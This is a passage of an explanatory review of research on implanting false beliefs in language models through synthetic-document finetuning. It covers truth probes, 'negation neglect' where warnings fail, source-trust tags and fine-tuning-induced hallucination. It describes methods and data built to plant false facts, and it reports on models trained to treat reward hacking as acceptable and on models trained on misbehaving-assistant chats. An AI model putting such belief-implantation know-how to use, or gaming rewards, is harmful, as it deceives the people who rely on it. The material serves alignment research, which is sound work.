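where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The researchers fit w and b to statements whose truth they know. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the further a statement lies along it, the more likely the probe is to call it true.

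Slocum and colleagues trained their **standard probe** on 200 statements that assign real things to categories, for example whether a certain Colombian airline is a company or a plant. None concerned the implanted facts. They then applied the probe to multiple-choice questions about an implanted fact, once with the false answer filled in and once with the true one. A question counted as a success for the implanted fact only if the probe got both wrong:

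P(true) > ½ for the false answer, and P(true) < ½ for the true answer

By this measure, SDF succeeded with most of the false facts, though not the most egregious ones. Prompting did too, even though prompted models tend to drop the same claims under pressure. The probe can apparently classify a claim as true because the model's current instructions present it as true. Telling the models to doubt their training lowered the prompted model's score more than the SDF-trained model's.

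The **adversarial probe** is a stricter test. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the same kind of documents for both. They also used 20 facts they had not implanted. For each of the 60 facts, they trained a probe on statements about the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. This time the training examples included implanted falsehoods, labelled as false. The probe identified the egregious and subtle falsehoods as false, but it missed all the falsehoods about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

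The probes may disagree because the model represents the cake claim as both true and surprising. The standard probe was trained on statements about topics such as airlines and plants, where surprise didn't help distinguish true from false, so it would detect only that the claim is represented as true. The adversarial probe was trained on 19 other implanted falsehoods. If the model represents these as surprising too, the probe can learn to treat surprise as a sign of falsehood, and it would then classify the cake claim as false.

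Slocum and colleagues think an adversarial probe relies on the many expressions of surprise in the synthetic documents. They broke the probe's direction down into features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. Some of the features that counted against a statement respond to conspiracy theories or wrong geography, as one would expect of a truth probe. Another responds to hypothetical physics, such as a helium balloon lifting an elephant. Some features that counted in a statement's favour respond to things being normal or conventional.

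The researchers included implanted true facts so that a probe couldn't do well just by rejecting everything the model had learned from synthetic documents. When they left the true facts out, the probe did catch more of the falsehoods from before the cutoff.

The model may therefore still believe a claim that the adversarial probe detects, as Slocum and colleagues point out. Escaping detection is also weaker evidence of belief than it seems. The model had never read about real events after its cutoff, so false claims about them didn't have to replace anything it knew. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of Assad, so the false versions often seemed likelier to the model even before training. The three facts from before the cutoff are better evidence, although an 8B model may know little about some of the pre-cutoff events, such as Estonian coalition politics.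 Besides using different probes, the two tests used different models and training. The 70B model had learned one fact alongside web text, while the 8B model had learned 40 facts without any web text.

Smith and colleagues want to test lie detectors on models whose beliefs are known. They conclude from this study that SDF sometimes implants a belief and sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. They add that checking for an implanted belief takes essentially the same methods as checking for any other belief. Researchers therefore still have to find out whether a model believes the claim they trained into it.

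### Which features of the documents matter

In an appendix to the study, the researchers examine what makes the documents effective. They began with a poor set, in which some documents contradicted the universe context, some mentioned the claim only vaguely, and some contained placeholders like "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the documents with a different aim each time. Making them consistent with the universe context and making them state the claim clearly and directly both helped a great deal. Making them more realistic helped much less.

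The sources cited in the documents also made little difference. Claude rewrote the finished documents to cite well-known people and institutions, plausible invented ones, or none at all, and the three sets worked equally well. A model trained on a version in everyday language did worse on some tests, especially Context Comparison, where it has to weigh two technical descriptions. But this rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the vocabulary may not be the cause.

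The researchers asked the original Llama model to rate 40 of the documents for each fact, and for many facts it rated them as very likely machine-written. Training on them changed its beliefs anyway. After training, it rated the documents as more realistic than before, sometimes more realistic than real web pages. Either the model doesn't assess a text's origin during training, or the assessment has little effect on what it learns.

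Documents worked better than plain explanatory text with the same number of tokens. Together with the earlier finding about variety, this suggests that the training text needs to present the claim in many different settings, and that whether the text looks authentic matters less.

Implanted facts began to take hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000, the model gave the false answer to most direct questions about the subtle facts and the facts from before the cutoff. Training on more documents increased belief in the egregious facts and raised scores on Context Comparison. Researchers can save money by repeating a small set of documents many times, but this works less well for egregious facts than for more plausible ones. For example, belief in the claim that reviewers skip code below a certain comment, as measured by open questions, was 80% when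 the model saw 40,000 documents once and 50% when it saw 2,000 documents about 20 times each.

The change to the model can be very small. A LoRA correction of rank 1, the smallest possible, also implanted the facts well, but training took ten passes over the documents instead of one.

### The document tag and the web text

Training a model only on documents about one claim teaches it that the claim is true, but also that texts tend to be about that claim. As a result, the model can bring the claim up even when it isn't relevant. For example, one model had learned from its documents that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, was a clear success. When a user asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model brought up Relyvrio.

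The tag and the web text are meant to undo this second lesson. Only the synthetic documents have the tag, `<DOCTAG>`, so the model can learn to predict the topic after the tag and ordinary text everywhere else. The loss excludes the tag, so the model never learns to write it. Web text alone reduced salience, and adding the tag reduced it further, while reducing belief only slightly. Salience was higher with the tag but no web text, perhaps because every fine-tuning document then had the tag.

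Including the tag in the loss weakened belief, especially on Context Comparison and on questions about consequences. The researchers also tried excluding the first third of each document from the loss, or replacing the tag with a summary at the start of each document, but the plain tag gave one of the best compromises between low salience and strong belief. Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also lowered salience, but it weakened belief.

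Some models trained without these precautions could name the implanted topic when the researchers said that they had recently been trained on false information and asked what it was. But they named it about as often when asked about recent *true* information, so their answers probably reflected the topic's salience rather than self-knowledge. The tag removed almost all of the ability to name the topic.

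Training also leaves a trace in the activations. Slocum and colleagues ran a small Qwen model on ordinary web text before and after SDF without the tag, and took the average difference in its activations. When they translated this difference into words, the words related to the implanted topic, although the web text did not. When they added the difference to the trained model's activations, the model wrote text resembling the synthetic documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Minder and colleagues, examines this effect with five false facts, including the cake claim. There too, training on fewer documents or more unrelated text weakened the trace. An investigator might therefore find out what a test model was trained on without asking it any questions.

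The final recipe still leaves the model somewhat more likely than before to mention the topic. Researchers who want a more salient fact can leave out the tag. The experiments on training order raise the separate question of whether the tag also affects reality drift, in which a model starts to treat unrelated invented things as real.

### Chats in place of documents

Generated chats implanted facts as effectively as documents did, but only when the loss also covered the user's messages. In one chat for the cake claim, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for reading on "critical temperature standards". The assistant replies that professional bakers universally recognise 450°F, and lists sources and reasons.

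Slocum and colleagues don't establish why the user's side matters. The extra text it gives the model to learn from may not be enough to explain the effect. This user's message has about 40 words and the answer about 180, so including the message adds less than a quarter, and the message never states the temperature.

Another explanation, also an inference, is that the mask affects what the model has to learn. If the loss covers only the assistant's words, the model can reduce it by learning how the assistant talks about ovens. If the loss also covers the user's words, the model has to predict people who already treat the baking temperature as a professional standard. A change in the model's general expectations about the world would help it predict both speakers, while a habit specific to the assistant would help with only one. Training on documents also encourages the general change, because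 many different kinds of author take the claim for granted.

Training on chats can still work despite the mask. Slocum and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on such chats through the company's fine-tuning service, which presumably leaves the user's messages out of the loss as usual. The models took up the false facts strongly, and the largest model did so most strongly.

### How far the change spreads

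If a model really came to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, some of its other beliefs should shift too. A smaller replication with Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters measured this with a truth probe. The probe's direction was the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, w = μ_T − μ_F. For each implanted fact, the researcher had a language model write 20 related statements that the fact should make more likely but not imply, and then checked them by hand.

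In the 3B model, the probe's probability for the cake claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and its average for the related statements rose from 0.48 to 0.75. In the 8B model, the probability for the claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the average for the related statements hardly changed. Of the three facts in the replication, only the claim that arithmetic gives different results in different places clearly raised the average for its related statements in both models. The 3B model's judgments of unrelated statements also changed more, so some of what looks like reasoning from the new fact may be the result of a less precise edit.

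The probe is a weak point. Before any training, it assigned a probability of 0.94 in the 3B model to the claim that an invented dwarf planet had been discovered, so it was very unlikely to be measuring what the model knew about that claim.

The replication also found a side effect on how the probe scored plain truths and falsehoods, such as the claim that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. In the 8B model, the gap between the probe's average scores for true and false statements was 0.88 before training. It shrank to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false facts, and stayed the same after training on ordinary dialogue. Training on mathematics problems also shrank it, to 0.75, so the drop may come from training on any narrow subject rather than from a general loss in the model's ability to tell true from false.

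Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts, but note that safety researchers may also want to implant value judgements or whole systems of belief. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tries this with the same pipeline, tag and mix of web text. Its roughly 56,000 documents present reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their training environments. The researchers hoped that a model with this belief could learn to cheat on tasks without becoming misaligned more broadly. The documents did not prevent this broader misalignment, even though they totalled about 200 million tokens, ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for the cake claim.

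## Documents that say their own claim is false

Models adopt claims from documents that they would rate as machine-written, so they might also adopt claims from documents that carry a plain warning. Slocum and colleagues tested this by starting every training document with a sentence saying that it was synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the invented story and listed which parts were untrue. The warnings weakened belief in the egregiously false claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. Yet models easily noticed the warning when asked whether such a document was trustworthy.

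In 2026, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues studied this effect in more detail and named it **negation neglect**, in a paper of the same name.

### Ed Sheeran's gold medal

The researchers made up six claims. One was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics, which Noah Lyles actually won. Two others were that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming and that Brennan Holloway, a fictional man, works as a dentist. The researchers generated about 10,000 documents for each claim, using a pipeline much like the one for the cake documents.

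They then added warnings of several sentences before and after each text. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reprints one of these warnings, which describes the achievement, the preparation and all the details as untrue and tells readers not to treat any of it as real. A stricter version also had reminders directly before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

The main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Mayne and colleagues trained a separate copy on each claim and asked each copy 50 questions of four kinds, some designed to detect a model that only repeats the documents. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true, averaged here over the six claims.

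| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| Training on documents that also give the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings, placed in the prompt | 15.3% |

When the model trained on the documents, the warnings lowered its belief in the claims by less than four points. When the same documents were in its prompt, the model mostly rejected the claims. Adding reminders around every sentence that the claims were false made little difference to what the model believed after training. Mayne and colleagues found the effect in every model they tried, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI.

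The models also reasoned from the claim. In one question, a user who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds asked who would win a race against Sheeran in 2024. Models trained on the documents with warnings answered that Sheeran would win "by a massive margin", according to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*.

Penman, an independent researcher, found the same effect in a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using the original documents. After training, the model treated the Sheeran claim as false in 22% of its answers, whether or not the documents had warnings. It treated the dentist claim as false in 30% of its answers when the documents had no warnings and in none when they did, though the 30% figure varied a lot between runs.

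### What the next-token loss rewards

Suppose a training document reads, "The following story is false. Ed Sheeran won the 100m gold. He thanked his sprint coach. None of this happened." The model is trained to predict all of these words, but different knowledge helps it predict different parts.

| Words to predict | Text just before them | Knowledge that helps |
|---|---|---|
| "is false" | "The following story" | These documents open with a warning |
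| "100m gold" | "Ed Sheeran won the" | The claim |
| "sprint coach" | "He thanked his" | The claim |
| "None of this happened" | The whole story | These documents close with a warning |

Training on this document rewards the model at most weakly for connecting Sheeran with falsehood. When the model predicts "is false" in the opening warning, Sheeran's name has not yet appeared. Knowing that Sheeran never won could help the model predict the warning in the last sentence, but the opening warning already makes that one likely.

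The warning also barely changes which words come next in the story. For a word x in the story, the loss is −log p(x | w, s), where w is the warning and s is the story so far. So a model that ignores the warning, with p(x | w, s) = p(x | s), gets almost as low a loss as one that uses it. But if a chat prompt contains the document and the user asks whether Sheeran won, the right answer depends on w.

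This explanation is only an interpretation of the training objective. Mayne and colleagues instead argue that training has an **inductive bias**, a tendency to reach one solution among several that fit the data, and that here the bias favors representing the claim as true. To test this, they trained a smaller Qwen model on documents claiming that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, with reminders around every sentence. At the same time, they trained it on 150 questions about the claim, paired with answers the model had given before training on any of the documents. In those answers, the model either denied the eruption or didn't mention it.

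The model learned to deny the eruption in chats, and it still predicted unseen documents of the same kind as well as a model trained without the questions. Both models' loss on those documents fell from 2.00 at the start of training to 1.12. So a model can learn the documents without believing the claim. But when the researchers continued training on the documents without the questions, belief in the claim rose quickly. They call this explanation partial because it doesn't show where the bias comes from.

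Penman suggests that the number of tokens may matter, because a short warning contributes much less to the loss than a long story. That can't be the whole explanation, since reminders around every sentence add a lot of warning text yet hardly reduce belief in the claim.

One of the paper's authors later described a short experiment, not included in the paper, that fits the loss-based explanation. The researchers put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, left that paragraph out of the loss, and trained the model to produce a whole document as the reply. The model did not take up the claim at all, probably because it could predict "100m gold" from the paragraph in the user's message, so storing the claim in its weights would have done little to reduce the loss.

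The same reason may explain an exception that Slocum and colleagues found. They trained a model on chats whose system prompt gave the full false story, described it as false, and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer expressed the belief. They suggest that training changed only the part of the model that handles role-play. But the prompt also contained the story, so the model could have copied from it. Putting such an instruction at the top of a document reduced belief but did not prevent it for every fact.

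### Changing the gradient instead of the text

Penman's experiments show that a model can store both a story and the fact that it is fictional. Training normally follows the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the loss. Penman trained small networks, called Goggles, that take the model's activations and gradients as input during training and add a correction to the gradient. Goggles learn this correction from a copy of the model whose prompt contains the story and a note that it is fictional. The aim is for a model trained through Goggles to answer as that copy does, but without the prompt.

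Once trained, Goggles can be applied to new documents that carry no warning. With Goggles applied, Qwen3-8B treated the Sheeran claim as false in 94% of its answers and the dentist claim as false in 76%. Its scores on two general tests stayed within measurement error. Training the model directly on answers from a copy that treats the story as fictional produced rates of 95% and 100%, but this method requires new questions and answers for every claim.

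Penman tested Goggles only on this 8-billion-parameter model. They also stop working if the later training uses a lower learning rate than the one they were built for.

### Wordings that work, and labels that don't

The most effective change was to put the negation inside the claim. Mayne and colleagues wrote new documents that treat the claim as a myth, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Belief fell to 0% for one of the two claims they tested and 7% for the other. Predicting "not" after "Ed Sheeran did" now lowers the model's loss, so knowing that the claim is false directly helps it predict the text. The documents also no longer contain long passages written as if the claim were true.

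The 7% was for Holloway, the invented dentist. When asked an open question, the model answered that he was not a dentist, but it still wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. Training on repeated statements that Holloway is not a dentist had apparently made the model associate his name with dentistry. When the researchers left words about dentistry out of the loss, belief fell to 1.6%.

*Represented but misread* (2026), which examines models before and after post-training, reports a similar confusion between association and truth. The researchers trained a truth probe on simple statements that place a city in a country, then applied it to negated ones. In models that had only been pre-trained, the probe got the negated statements backwards because its output depended on whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". These models had not been trained on new documents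 about the cities, so the result only suggests what may happen in SDF.

Adding corrections to the documents, for example that Lyles won the race, reduced belief less than negating the claim itself did. With corrections, belief still averaged 39.9% and was highest for the more plausible claims.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced the warnings with four other kinds of label, including ones that presented the story as fiction, attributed it to an unreliable source such as a debunked conspiracy website, or gave the claim a 3% chance of being true. In the smaller Qwen model, belief rose from 12.0% to above 97% with every kind of label, whether the labels appeared only at the start and end of a document or around each sentence. Cited sources similarly had a small effect in the cake experiments.

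This could be convenient for a developer who wants the model to learn from synthetic documents. A commenter on *alignment pretraining could backfire* recommends telling a model that the stories it trains on are synthetic, and doubts that this would make them less effective.

Labels on bad behaviour are a greater concern. Mayne and colleagues generated conversations in which an assistant misbehaves, began each with a warning that the model should not respond like this, and trained models on them. Qwen3-30B-A3B became misaligned at rates comparable to training without the warning, especially on questions close to the training examples, though this was not true of all models. The misalignment rates lay between those for training without a warning and those for training on good behaviour, so an online essay, *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, treats the warning as a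 partial success.

Inoculation prompting is a method for limiting the harm when reinforcement learning rewards cheating. Developers tell the model during training that it may cheat, then remove this permission afterwards, hoping that the model has learned to cheat only when permitted. This often reduces cheating a good deal, but rarely to its level before training. Both methods rely on the model tying what it learns to a piece of text that will later be absent. One reader of the essay suggested that inoculation prompting might work better because the added text may limit how far a behaviour spreads to other situations, while doing little about the exact behaviour in the training examples.

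### Will stronger models outgrow this?

Negation neglect also affects how far researchers can rely on SDF with ordinary documents, which carry no warning that their claims are false. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that SDF seems to work for a surprising reason, which makes it less robust and less likely to work on future models. The worry is that models may believe synthetic documents because training makes little use of the evidence against them, rather than because the documents are convincing. A model that used this evidence could reject ordinary SDF documents too, since even current models can often recognise them as synthetic.

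In an earlier talk, *Deluding AIs*, the paper's co-author Owain Evans suggested that a model might work out through long reasoning that its developers had deceived it, and that future models might be harder to deceive. Another co-author described a test in the discussion that hints at this. The researchers had trained Kimi K2.5 on documents in which an earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023, with no warnings that the claim was false. When asked about that year, the model often mentioned the earthquake in its reasoning but dismissed it as fiction, for example as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. The co-author thought the learning rate had probably been too low, so the model may just have learned the claim weakly.

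Greater ability alone may not be enough to stop a model from believing claims that its training documents say are false. The large Qwen model understood the warnings when the text was in its prompt, but it still believed the claims after training on the same text. Slocum and colleagues also compared models of different sizes and found that implanted beliefs were no weaker in the larger ones.

Another reader asked whether negation neglect would disappear under conditions closer to pre-training, with lower learning rates and more varied data, since models know that Harry Potter is fictional. One author replied that this was worth testing, and that models may have seen too few documents with such warnings to learn how to treat them. Pre-training might teach them this if it covered many claims, each with both documents that carry the warnings and documents that plainly describe the claim as false.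 A small version of this test in the paper's appendix had mixed or negative results.

The author pointed out that many texts directly describe the Harry Potter series as fiction. In an unpublished experiment, the researchers trained models on equal numbers of documents that asserted a claim and documents that denied it within the sentence that stated it. Belief in the more egregious claims ended up near zero.

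This reply leaves much of the objection unanswered. If models neglect warnings because they have rarely had to learn from them, developers could remove the weakness by changing the training data, without making the model more intelligent. They might even do so by accident if future pre-training data contains many labelled falsehoods alongside reliable accounts of the same events. A model could learn to heed warnings, since training on questions and answers can teach it to trust some documents more than others.

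## Question-and-answer training that teaches a model which documents to trust

In the experiments on warnings, noticing a warning did little to help the model predict the rest of its training data. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested labels that do help. They trained a model on statements from two invented sources and on questions whose answers agreed with one source and contradicted the other. They then trained it on new statements from both sources, with no questions about them, and it learned more from the source that had agreed with the answers.

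This is called **implicit meta-learning**. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. It is implicit here because the training is ordinary next-token prediction, with no extra objective that rewards meta-learning. The result matters for SDF because chat training often comes after the documents, and its answers may agree or disagree with them. In this section, "trust" only means that a model relies on a source's statements when it answers questions.

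### Two tags and four aliases

The researchers took 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with random strings called aliases. A short "definition" links an alias to a person and starts with a tag, another random string that stands for the definition's source. Suppose the tags are "tarvix" and "molkeb". Then "tarvix xyz Cleopatra" means that, according to the tarvix source, xyz is Cleopatra. The tags have no meaning before training, so any difference in how the model treats them must come from the training.

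Four people are enough to show the design:

| Stage | Definition | Question in the training data | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tarvix xyz Cleopatra | What did xyz do? | Queen |
| 1 | molkeb abc Socrates | In which country did abc live? | UK |
| 2 | tarvix bgn Darwin | None | None |
| 2 | molkeb qwe Curie | None | None |

In stage 1, the definitions and the questions are separate training texts, so the model has to connect them through the alias. Storing a tarvix definition, such as that xyz is Cleopatra, lowers the model's loss because it makes "Queen" easier to predict. Storing a molkeb definition, such as that abc is Socrates, raises the loss because the model becomes more likely to predict Greece when the answer in the training text is "UK".

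Stage 2 contains only definitions, for people who did not appear in stage 1. The researchers then ask the model for the occupations of bgn and qwe. If the model had taken up both definitions equally, it would answer "scientist" equally often for both. In the paper's illustration, it gives Darwin's occupation for bgn but answers "King" for qwe. Stage 2 training does not reward this difference, and the training loss was nearly the same for both kinds of definition.

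The main experiment used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and repeated the training 20 times with new tags and a new division of the people. Krasheninnikov and colleagues plot the scores without listing them and describe the differences as "small but significant". The difference was larger when they asked the model to name the person behind an alias.

On that naming test, definitions under a third tag, which the model had never seen before stage 2, did better than those under the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. So on this test, the model seems to have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to give extra weight to the reliable one. When the researchers trained on the data from both stages at once, definitions under the reliable tag did best.

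The tags don't have to be perfectly reliable to have an effect. When each source agreed with the answers half of the time, the tags made no difference. When the reliable source agreed 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the tag mattered more than the answers did. The model relied more on a tarvix definition that the training answers contradicted than on a molkeb definition that they supported. If this carries over to chats, a few contradicting answers would do little to reduce the model's trust in a source that is usually right.

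The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, perhaps because smaller ones have learned too few facts about Socrates to detect a contradiction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found it in Llama 2 7B and two other language models, and found a weak version in a tiny model trained from scratch on definitions of numbers.

Berglund and colleagues give exact scores for a similar experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023). They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two news sources, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews", described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions without a source that matched one of the two sources' descriptions. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do.

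| How often TechNews matched the descriptions without a source | How often the model gave the TechNews version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

These differences may look so large because the two sources contradict each other about every chatbot, so even a slight preference for one source can decide the answer. The test also measures only recall. When the researchers tried to get a model to act like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, early results were inconclusive.

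### Why the tag still matters when the questions stop

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two main explanations, which could both be true. The first concerns gradients. Training on a definition moves the weights a small step against the gradient g_def of the loss on that definition. The same step changes the loss on a question about that person by approximately

ΔL_question ≈ −η · (g_def · g_question)

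where η is the step size and g_question is the gradient of the loss on the question and its answer. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also makes the right answer more likely. If they are at right angles, the model can learn to recite the definition while its answers stay the same.

Stage 1 may move the weights to a point where the gradients for tarvix definitions align with the gradients for their questions better than those for molkeb definitions do. To check this, the researchers measured the angle between the definition and question gradients for the people in stage 2, using a model that had only gone through stage 1. The tarvix gradients were better aligned, although the model had not yet trained on any of those people's definitions.

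The cause of the alignment is less clear. Training on small batches of examples is known to favour weights at which the gradients from different batches agree, and this tendency weakens as the batches grow. The effect of the tags also weakened with larger batches, and effectively disappeared when every step used the whole dataset. But the model also learned less overall with large batches, so this evidence is ambiguous.

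The other explanation is **selective retrieval**. The model may store statements from the two sources in slightly different places in its weights, and learn during stage 1 to draw mainly on one of those places when it answers. The researchers trained a classifier to tell, from the model's activations during a question, which tag had introduced the alias, but the classifier did no better than chance. The model therefore probably doesn't recall the tag and then decide whether to believe the definition. Selective retrieval remains possible, because the model might still retrieve only from the place where tarvix definitions are stored.

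Another interpretation is that the tags come to mean something like "it is true that" and "it is false that". The researchers find this helpful but don't count it as an explanation, because nothing in the loss requires the model to apply those meanings to new people. They also ran stage 2 alone with the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested on names, but not when tested on facts about the people's lives. This fits the later finding that models learn surprisingly little from being told that a document is false. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes implicit meta-learning as inference to the best explanation, since a source's reliability would explain why the answers keep matching it. This describes the behaviour well but doesn't explain how the network produces it.

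### Chats that confirm or contradict the documents

Suppose a developer implants 20 facts through SDF and then trains the model on chats about only ten of them. By analogy with the tags, answers that agree with the documents should make the model rely more on the other ten facts, and answers that contradict the documents should make it rely less on those ten facts. The model would need some sign that all 20 facts have the same origin, such as the document tag or a shared writing style.

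The order of training is a problem for this analogy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model the questions before the new definitions or together with them, whereas chat training after SDF starts after the model has learned every fact. If aligned gradients cause the effect, the chats would change how much the model learns from later documents but would leave the ten untested facts mostly as they were. If selective retrieval causes it, the chats could change how readily the model uses facts it has already stored.

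The unexplained result with the third tag also suggests that contradicting answers may be able to lower a model's trust in a new set of documents more than confirming answers can raise it, because the model has no reason to distrust the documents at the start.

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that tests this directly by following SDF with chat training that confirms or contradicts the documents. Researchers could train a model on two sets of facts in documents with different tags, then on chats that confirm half of one set and contradict half of the other, and then ask it about the remaining facts. A control model trained on unrelated chats would show how much of any change comes from chat training in general.

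Two existing experiments come close to testing whether a model's trust extends to facts that the chats leave out, but they cannot show this because their chats covered the facts being tested. In the Vesuvius experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the chats contradicted the claim made in the documents. Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with synthetic chats that stated the facts to be implanted.

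Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested whether the training carries over to new facts. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model for answering chat questions as if a given fact were true, without mentioning where it had found the fact. On most of their tests, the model then did this more often with facts it had never trained on. But each fact was in the prompt, so the model may have learned only how to treat its prompt, not how to treat documents from earlier training. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers also trained the model on documents about false facts, each behind the same kind of tag. They included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

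### Answers the model has no basis for

Chat training can also make a model less accurate without contradicting any document. Suppose the chat data includes the question of when John Estes was born, with the answer 1987, but none of the model's earlier training documents mention him. The model can lower its loss by memorising the year, or by learning to give a plausible year for anyone those documents don't mention. Several researchers had suspected that learning the second behaviour leads models to make things up.

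In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of fine-tuning on new facts, using Google's PaLM 2-S model. They asked the model each question in ten different prompts, sampled many answers, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers, keeping the number of examples fixed and varying the share of unknown facts.

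The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, but as it learned them, it got worse at questions outside the training data. A linear formula summarises the results well:

Accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half of the examples are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% for a model that has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned the other half too. Stopping the training early avoids most of the drop in accuracy. In the worst case, with only unknown facts and very long training, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. Even on the questions that the original model had always answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

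The suspicion about John Estes concerns invented answers about strangers, so it does not fully explain why these models also gave wrong answers about things they had known. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same loss in newer models. They trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and its accuracy on other facts it had known well fell from 93% to 78%. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

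To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught models invented facts about places with either realistic names, such as Bergadena, or random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb42. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece could make a model give wrong answers about real cities like Milan, and the damage grew with the number of such facts. The random identifiers did almost no damage, even with a million new facts. If the damage came from a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have caused it. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from interference, meaning that new facts disturb the stored representations of similar things.

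Synthetic documents contain many invented people and places with realistic names, so they might cause this interference too. But both studies taught the facts through short questions and answers, and training on many varied documents may affect the model differently.

Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the damage with self-distillation, which penalizes the model during training when its predictions drift from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly all of the new facts, and its accuracy on old ones fell by only about 2 points. The method also cut the loss of accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7 with 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses.

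Models may still learn to guess as well. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier work in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the same way as the unfamiliar examples in their training data. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), by Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, provides more recent evidence. In their best method, they broke the answers in a chat dataset into single claims and asked the model about each one in several ways before training it on the dataset. They removed claims the model could not recall consistently, and if too little of an answer remained, they could replace it with a refusal.

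They then had a Qwen model write biographies of 500 people. After ordinary chat training, 36% of its claims were correct, compared with 56% after training on the edited answers. But refusals also rose from 4 to 252, and the total number of correct claims fell by about half. The refusals were mostly about people for whom the model with ordinary chat training had invented facts, so training on the edited answers seems to have taught the model more about when to answer.

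### Teaching the facts before the answers

Another solution is to use SDF to teach a model the facts before training it on answers that use them. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, Prereq-Tune, which keeps facts and skills in two separate LoRA adapters.

In the first stage, they train a knowledge correction on statements such as "John Estes was born in 1987", each paraphrased several times. The training objective is the same as in SDF, but most of the texts are much shorter. In the second stage, they freeze this correction and train a skill correction on the task itself, such as writing a biography of Estes. The skill correction doesn't need to memorise or guess the birth year, because the knowledge correction already supplies it. Finally, they remove the knowledge correction, so the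 finished model consists of the original weights and the skill correction.

The method works even when every person in the training data is invented. In its full version, the researchers prepare several knowledge corrections with different facts about the same people. For example, one contains only the birth year of an invented person, Avery Linwood, and another contains only the birthplace. The skill correction has to produce a biography that fits whichever knowledge correction is present, so it has to use the facts stored in the rest of the model instead of memorising a single biography.

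Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on biographies of real people. With ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies, 32.7% of the model's claims were correct. Prereq-Tune raised this to 45.3%, although it used only biographies of invented people. Training on the same invented biographies without the first stage lowered accuracy to 15.4%. The Prereq-Tune model also made fewer claims per biography, which tends to raise accuracy, but it was still more accurate than models that made similar numbers of claims. On short factual questions the improvement was much smaller, from 46.4% to 47.9%.

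The finished question-answering model retained almost none of the invented facts. Without the knowledge correction, it answered 4% of the questions about them correctly, about the same as a model that had never seen them. A model trained directly on the invented questions and answers got 58% right.

Another test comes close to the missing experiment on trust. The researchers made two new knowledge corrections that contradict each other. In one, the invented Mira Telka is an astrophysicist, and in the other an architect. They added each separately to a skill correction that had never trained with either of them or with any of the people they describe. The model gave the answer that matched the added knowledge correction 94.8% of the time for the first and 95.4% for the second.

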